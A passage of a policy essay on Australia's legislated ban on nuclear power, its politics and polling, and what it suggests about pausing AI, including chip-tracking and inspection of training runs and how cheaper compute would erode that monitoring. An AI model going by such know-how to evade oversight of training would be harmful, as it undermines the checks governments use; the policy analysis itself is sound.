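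The election result is therefore weak evidence of what voters thought about the ban. The Coalition offered repeal and a large public building programme as one package, so somebody who thought nuclear power should be legal but didn't want to pay for it might well have voted against the package. The ban also played little part in stopping the plan. Even if an earlier parliament had already repealed both provisions, the defeat would still have stopped Dutton's reactors, because the government was supposed to build them.

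### From building reactors to permitting them

The Coalition kept its promise to repeal the ban but dropped its plan to build reactors. During talks with the Nationals, Sussan Ley, who succeeded Dutton, promised to remove the federal ban, which the Nationals had made a condition of renewing the alliance. In November 2025 the Liberal Party's *Affordable and Responsible* proposed lifting the "moratorium" so that Australia "can consider" nuclear technologies. The new policy named no sites and promised no government-owned reactors, but it would have let the Clean Energy Finance Corporation, a government-owned green bank, put money into nuclear power. The party presented the paper as a statement of principles, with a detailed plan to follow.

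Angus Taylor, who had kept the ban in place as energy minister, later replaced Ley as Liberal leader. In *Our Plan for Cheaper Power*, issued under him, the party now promises to "lift the ban on nuclear power" and to back any affordable, reliable technology. In September 2026 the Coalition published eight energy priorities, which MacroBusiness' *Coalition sound and fury about energy nothing* (2026) reproduces. The fifth is to "repeal all legislative prohibition on nuclear energy", so that Australia can evaluate it on its merits.

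A federal government can't repeal state laws, and the Coalition's allies in Queensland would not help. *Queensland insists it will power data centres with coal and gas* (Hannam, 2026) reported that the state's conservative premier, David Crisafulli, rejected key parts of the September plan and declined to back it on nuclear power. Two of Dutton's seven sites were in Queensland, and the state's government has no plans to repeal its own ban.

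Nobody in the Coalition has given a full public account of why it stopped promising to build reactors, but three reasons seem likely. Repeal costs the budget almost nothing, so Labor can't ask what the Coalition would cut to pay for it. Repeal also gives the Nationals what they demanded without committing the Liberals to seven sites. Finally, changes in the Liberals' own policy had weakened the case for public reactors. In 2024 they argued that reaching net zero emissions by 2050 required nuclear power, which would replace closing coal plants. By November 2025 they had abandoned the net zero target, and Taylor plans to keep coal plants running for as long as possible. Reactors had become one option among several, left to private investors.

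### Data centres as the missing customer

That policy needs private investors who want reactors, and Australia has never had any. Since late 2025 the Coalition has argued that artificial intelligence will attract them. After a visit to the United States, Tehan told a business conference that private capital was flowing into reactors there and that it had "all been driven by AI" (transcript in Tehan 2025, *AFR Energy and Climate Summit*). After his own trip in 2026, Liberal frontbencher Jonno Duniam said representatives of large AI and data-centre companies had made clear to him that they would be "seriously looking to nuclear SMRs" (small modular reactors) for their Australian operations if the ban were not in place.

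If Duniam is right, the ban may now be having a practical effect, and the companies would be the first private customers it has blocked. Demand from data centres is growing. Australia has about 165 of them, with another 225 planned or proposed. The market operator expects their share of electricity use on the main grid to rise from 2.8 per cent in 2025–26 to as much as 13 per cent a decade later, according to nuclear-news' *Australia* (2026), an article on an anti-nuclear website. But Duniam's evidence is a politician's report of private conversations, and companies can express interest without committing any money. The same article cites an analysis by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, which found that in the United States technology companies mostly sign contracts to buy power later or make modest investments in young reactor firms, and rarely pay for construction.

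In November 2026 the Australian Conservation Foundation, which had helped shape the 1998 amendments, published a report disputing the argument. It found that nobody had yet built a commercial reactor with the factory methods supposed to make small reactors cheap. Russia and China had each finished one small plant, late and over budget. Supplying Australia's data centres from small reactors would cost $8.5 billion to $12.2 billion a year, compared with $780 million to $2 billion from large solar farms, according to The Queenslander's *Artificial intelligence, nuclear power a costly combo* (2026), another AAP report.

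The solar figure makes the foundation's case look stronger than it is. Data centres run all night, so they need more than solar panels. At GenCost's prices for small reactors, the foundation's totals imply demand of 17 to 20 million megawatt-hours a year. Solar power would then cost roughly $40 to $115 per megawatt-hour, which at the lower end leaves little for storage or backup. A fairer comparison uses GenCost's $141 to $152 per megawatt-hour for a whole low-emissions grid, including storage. That gives about $2.4 billion to $3 billion a year, which narrows the gap but supports the foundation's conclusion, since it is still only about a third of the lowest figure for small reactors.

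Canavan, now leader of the Nationals, argues more from supply than from price. He said that month that the ban on nuclear power and what he calls de facto bans on coal and gas make it "almost impossible" to meet data centres' requirements. Small reactors would not relieve a shortage soon, since even Dutton's plan had none running before 2035.

Labor still opposes lifting the ban, arguing that nuclear power is the most expensive form of energy and that renewables and gas can meet the country's needs. Bowen has called nuclear power for data centres a "pipe dream". The government is instead preparing rules for new data centres, including standards for their power supply, and expected to publish draft legislation before the end of 2026.

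### Public opinion since the election

Supporters of repeal now say the public agrees with them. A YouGov poll of 1,550 people in October 2026 found that 63 per cent thought Australia should consider nuclear power and 56 per cent supported removing the legal restrictions. Nuclear for Australia, which campaigns for nuclear power, paid for the poll, according to World Nuclear News' *Cross-party interest in Australian nuclear future, poll suggests* (2026). The group's founder, Will Shackel, said, as the Coalition now does, that repeal would not commit Australia to building plants.

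Other polls find less support. Conjointly, a market research firm, surveyed 1,449 adults in May 2026 and found slightly more opponents than supporters. An Essential poll from March, released by the pro-nuclear group WePlanet Australia, had supporters well ahead. The Lowy Institute, a think tank, had found a clear majority in favour before the election (*Nuclear energy*, 2024).

| Survey | Subject of the question | Result |
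|---|---|---|
| Lowy Institute, 2024 | Using nuclear power "alongside other sources of energy" | 61% support, 37% oppose |
| Griffith University, 2024 | Keeping the ban | 59% keep, 30% against the ban |
| Cameron and colleagues, 2025 | Using nuclear power to generate electricity | 38% support, 37% oppose |
| Essential, March 2026 | Nuclear energy | 44% support, 27% oppose |
| Conjointly, May 2026 | Nuclear energy | 32% support, 35% oppose, 33% neutral |
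| YouGov, October 2026 | Considering nuclear power | 63% support |
| YouGov, October 2026 | Removing legal restrictions so that Australia can consider it | 56% support |

Much of the spread between polls comes from how the questions were asked. The Lowy Institute offered no neutral answer, and hardly anyone said they didn't know. When Conjointly offered one, a third of people chose it. Agreeing to "consider" nuclear power also commits people to very little. In the two surveys that asked about the law, 59 per cent favoured keeping the ban in 2024 and 56 per cent favoured removing the restrictions in 2026. Opinion may have shifted once repeal was no longer tied to a plan for seven power stations, but YouGov's question also gave people a reason to say yes. The Essential series is better evidence of a real change, with opposition falling from 53 per cent in 2011, after the Fukushima accident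 in Japan, to its lowest level since the series began in 2009.

The next federal election is due by 2028. At the start of December 2026, the Coalition was third on first preferences in Sondagio's average of recent polls, behind Labor and the right-wing populist party One Nation. In a straight contest with Labor, after other voters' preferences were distributed, the Coalition led by 52.3 to 47.7 per cent.

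## What can the ban show about banning or pausing AI?

Published arguments that name Australia's ban as a model for restraining AI are hard to find. Australians who discuss nuclear power and AI together are usually talking about electricity for data centres, as in The Strategist's *For long-term AI ambitions, Australia should think nuclear* (2025). Writers who want to slow or stop AI do cite nuclear power, but they mainly use examples from the United States, Germany and Italy. The Australian case would support the same argument, and the same objections apply to it.

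### Who cites nuclear bans, and for what

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, made an early case for slowing the technology down. She listed valuable technologies that she thought concern about safety or ethics had held back. One entry is "Nuclear energy", with no country or law named. She argued more broadly that people make real choices about technology, because the economic pressure to adopt it is weaker than most assume.

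Her colleagues at AI Impacts then looked at nuclear power more closely. *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) contrasts France, which embraced reactors, with the United States, Germany and Italy. Its one-sentence list of other countries where nuclear power is illegal includes Austria, Denmark, Ireland, Georgia and Uruguay, but not Australia. The group's master list, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, attributes the restraint to "Some Countries" and dates it from events in the United States, Italy and Germany.

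Academic work has mostly drawn on other parts of nuclear history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that take lessons for AI from the nuclear domain. They deal with the early years of atomic technology, international security, international institutions and domestic safety regulation. National bans on nuclear power are not among those topics. Even an Australian article, *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* (Muhammad Amir of Deakin University, for the Australian Institute of International Affairs), compares a pause on AI with nuclear arms control and does not mention Australia's ban.

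### The argument from precedent

The full argument would be that Australia could have had nuclear power and had a use for it, but Parliament banned it and the country has kept the ban for 28 years. On this argument, a country can give up a powerful technology for decades, so the adoption of advanced AI is not inevitable either.

The claim that Australia could have built nuclear power plants is sound. Australia had uranium, a research reactor and, in 1970, fourteen tenders from foreign suppliers. It would have needed help with the design and the fuel, but so did many countries that now run reactors.

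It is less clear that Australia had a use for reactors. AI Impacts studies cases in which somebody could expect to gain substantially from a technology but held back out of concern for harm to others. Nobody in the Australian case was holding back in this way. Utilities were free to propose reactors for decades and didn't, and the Treasury objected to the proposed Jervis Bay reactor because of its cost.

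Society might still have gained from nuclear power even if a power company would not. AI Impacts uses estimates of 25 deaths and 800,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide for each million megawatt-hours of coal power, and almost none of either for nuclear. If a 1,000-megawatt reactor producing about 7.8 million megawatt-hours a year replaced coal, those rates imply about 195 fewer deaths and 6 million fewer tonnes of carbon dioxide each year. Deaths depend heavily on how many people live downwind, so the Australian figure could be much lower. But no power company could have charged for those benefits. In *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, Korzekwa (2023) calls uncertainty about who would capture the value the biggest reason to doubt that such cases show strong resistance to temptation.

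Parliament banned nuclear power plants only after the country had gone without them for decades, and it has kept the ban, with an exception for submarine reactors. This refutes the crude claim that people build every useful machine they can, but it doesn't show that a law can restrain people who are determined to build one.

Grace's essay answers this objection well. Many machines don't exist because nobody has a reason to build them, and she argues that nobody would have a reason to build a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) if it would probably destroy the world. On this view, it doesn't matter that Australia's ban was easy, because a ban on superintelligence would also be easy once governments and companies understood the danger. But someone would have to persuade them first, and the companies now spending heavily on AI clearly expect to profit from it.

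### The cost of abstaining

In Australia, coal and, later, wind and solar were cheaper substitutes for nuclear power. More capable AI has no equally close substitute, because companies are developing it to do work that existing software can't do and that people do more slowly or at greater expense.

Advocates of a ban reply that they would prohibit much less than their critics suppose. *Can a technology really be stopped?* (If Anyone Builds It), part of the website for a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, would let people keep today's chatbots and self-driving cars, and favours exemptions for supervised medical AI. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) sets out a similar plan from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. Under that plan, governments would forbid the largest training runs, the computations that create new models, but let people keep using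 existing ones.

AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* adds that the rest of the economy would carry on if AI were banned or paused. American companies started almost no new reactors for decades after 1978, but other industries kept growing and inventing things.

These replies reduce the expected losses from an AI ban, but those losses would still exceed Australia's, because the ban would prevent the improvements that investors are paying for. Barnett's plan also works only if no existing model is too dangerous to use. He counts a model as dangerous if it could substantially help somebody develop a harmful successor. Once such a model existed, governments would have to control its use as well as the training of new ones. The losses from a ban also grow with delay, because businesses, armies and households come to depend on AI.

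Abstaining also has a slower drawback, which is lost skill. Korzekwa notes that a technology usually gets cheaper as people build more of it, so countries that stop building reactors also stop learning how to build them well. Australia's inexperience would make its first plant more expensive, and the Lowy Institute's *Nuclear power* warns of having to start "from zero" if circumstances change. For somebody who wants to prevent dangerous AI, lost skill would be an advantage. Korzekwa is unsure how much a ban on deployment would have this effect, since developers may be able to improve AI without releasing much of it.

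### Rivals

No foreign government gains a military lead when Australia decides not to build a nuclear power station, and South Korea's reactors don't make Australia's coal plants or solar farms work worse.

Governments see AI differently from nuclear power. Amir argues that they associate AI with survival and military advantage, and he doubts that Washington would accept a freeze if it could not confirm that Beijing was observing it. He writes that within a year of Washington tightening its controls on advanced chips, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was making chips of the kind the controls were meant to block. Australia's record supports his argument, since Parliament loosened the nuclear ban for the one project that involved military rivalry.

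A treaty is meant to remove the rivalry. Barnett accepts that a state that slows down alone risks falling behind, and concludes that restraint has to be global, with each side able to check the other. He cites the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union allowed intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. The website If Anyone Builds It argues that a country gives up nothing by staying out of the race, because nobody can enjoy the benefits of a superintelligence that kills everyone. Its page *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* concedes that some governments might not be convinced, which is why a treaty would need monitoring and enforcement.

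This answers the objection about rivals, but it uses START as the precedent instead of Australia's ban. START was a bargain between enemies who inspected each other. Australia banned nuclear power unilaterally, asked nothing of other countries in return and had no reason to check what they did.

### One country or the whole world

The Australian law stops reactors only in Australia, and the country sells uranium to others that run them. That policy is coherent if the main dangers are accidents and waste close to home. As Korzekwa observes, somebody worried about nuclear waste probably thinks two plants are about twice as bad as one, whereas a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world. In that case, a country that banned AI would still be exposed to systems built abroad.

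Two replies don't rely on a treaty. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt, suggests in *The Feasibility of a Pause* that many separate national laws might be enough. It notes that about 60 countries have banned human cloning fully or partly, and that there is no verified case of a cloned person. But cloning people offers little profit and no military advantage, so the example has the same weakness as the Australian case.

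AI Impacts offers a better reply, which is that most innovation in an industry happens in a few cities, and when regulation crushes one of these clusters, it does not usually move abroad. American regulation seems to have slowed reactor research worldwide, and countries building new plants still use designs from before 1970. AI also has few leading centres, so an American or Chinese ban could have effects far beyond the country that passed it. Australia was never a leading designer of power reactors, and its ban had no comparable effect. AI Impacts also warns that preventing an invention is much easier than stopping other countries from copying it.

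### Finding a reactor and finding a training run

Nobody could build a large reactor in secret, so Australia has never needed inspectors to look for hidden power stations. A data centre is just as hard to hide, but its purpose is not obvious from outside. Korzekwa points out that a data centre training an AI may look much like one updating a search engine.

Barnett proposes monitoring the chips used to train AI. Training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 of them, most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, and a handful of factories make nearly all the advanced chips. Governments could track new chips from the factory, move large clusters to monitored sites and check what they were running. A forbidden training run would then be more like a reactor, because it would need a large, expensive installation that inspectors could visit.

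The resemblance would fade as methods improved. Barnett reports estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a model takes 100,000 chips to train now, an equally capable one would take about 11,000 in two years at the slower rate and fewer than 30 at the faster one, assuming the same type of chip and the same training time. A finished model already needs only a few chips to run, and it can be copied like any other file.

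Barnett therefore thinks restraint would last more than a few months only if governments also limited research. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would ban work on more efficient AI chips and on new ways to make chips that inspectors could not track. Australia's law leaves nuclear research legal, so it offers no experience of such limits.

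### The missing industry

In 1998 no Australian company owned a power reactor or earned money from one. The uranium miners had a business to protect, and Parliament left mining legal. AI companies are rich and already lobby against regulation. Barnett expects them to resist restraint more strongly as they grow, partly because people who run such companies tend to believe in what they are building. The companies may also use their own AI systems to persuade the public.

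Germany is a better example for pause advocates here, because it closed an industry that was supplying at least a fifth of its electricity in 2010. According to research cited by AI Impacts, shutting about half of its plants added US$1.6 billion a year in operating costs and US$1.8 billion in climate damage, and air pollution killed about 1,100 more people a year. The savings on waste and accident risk came to about US$0.2 billion. The law stopped something valuable that companies wanted to keep doing. The protesters' contribution is less certain, and *Efficacy of AI Activism*, a review of past campaigns, put their influence on the phase-out at only 10 to 30 per cent.

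Even so, German electricity companies had other ways to generate power, and the government gave them twelve years after the Fukushima accident to finish closing their nuclear plants. A company that only develops AI would have more to lose from a halt.

### Bans that did not last

Australia's ban attracts attention because it has lasted, but anyone who studies only surviving bans will overestimate how long such laws usually last. A fair test would include every country that legislated against nuclear power and follow each one from the start, including those that later reversed their bans.

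The record in other countries is mixed. Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum after the Chernobyl disaster, and Italy had closed all four of its plants by 1990. A government elected in 2008 called the closures a mistake that had cost more than €50 billion and began planning new reactors. In 2011, after Fukushima, 94 per cent of voters rejected the plan. By 2025 another government had approved a bill to bring back nuclear power.

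Belgium passed a law in 2003 to phase out nuclear power, and its parliament repealed the law in May 2025. Denmark's parliament ruled out nuclear power in 1985, and forty years later its government announced a study of new reactor designs. Germany decided on a phase-out under a centre-left coalition, reversed that decision under Angela Merkel, and returned to a phase-out after the Fukushima accident.

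Belgium still had working reactors when it repealed its law, so repeal had an immediate use. Australia has no power reactors, which may be one reason its ban has outlived Belgium's. The AI Impacts project collects technologies that people gave up, not a sample of all attempts at restraint, which can make restraint look more successful than it is. But technologies that governments quietly abandoned leave few traces, so histories of technology may undercount restraint. Neither error can be measured from one country whose ban is still in force.

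### What current AI proposals would do

Barnett's plan resembles the Australian law in form. It would forbid training runs above a set amount of computing power and leave smaller ones legal, much as Parliament banned nuclear power plants but not research reactors. Both rules apply before any particular project has proved harmful. But Barnett's plan depends on tracking chips, limiting research and inspecting rivals, while the Australian ban has needed little more than forbidding officials to approve plants.

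According to Amir, the AI company Anthropic has instead argued that laboratories and governments should agree beforehand on ways to slow or halt development once AI systems pass set levels of capability, with work resuming when safeguards catch up. That would be a true moratorium because it would have a trigger and an end, both of which Australia's ban lacks.

The nearest Australian parallel to an AI company stopping voluntarily is the period before the bans, when utilities could have proposed reactors but chose not to. That choice saved the utilities money, but an AI company that pauses delays a product it wants to sell, and its competitors may carry on.

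Governments can also order a company to stop offering a model. Amir recounts that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models, which the company could do only by disabling them for everyone. Anthropic said the vulnerability that prompted the order could already be reproduced in rival systems. Unlike Australia's nuclear ban, the order took away something people were using.
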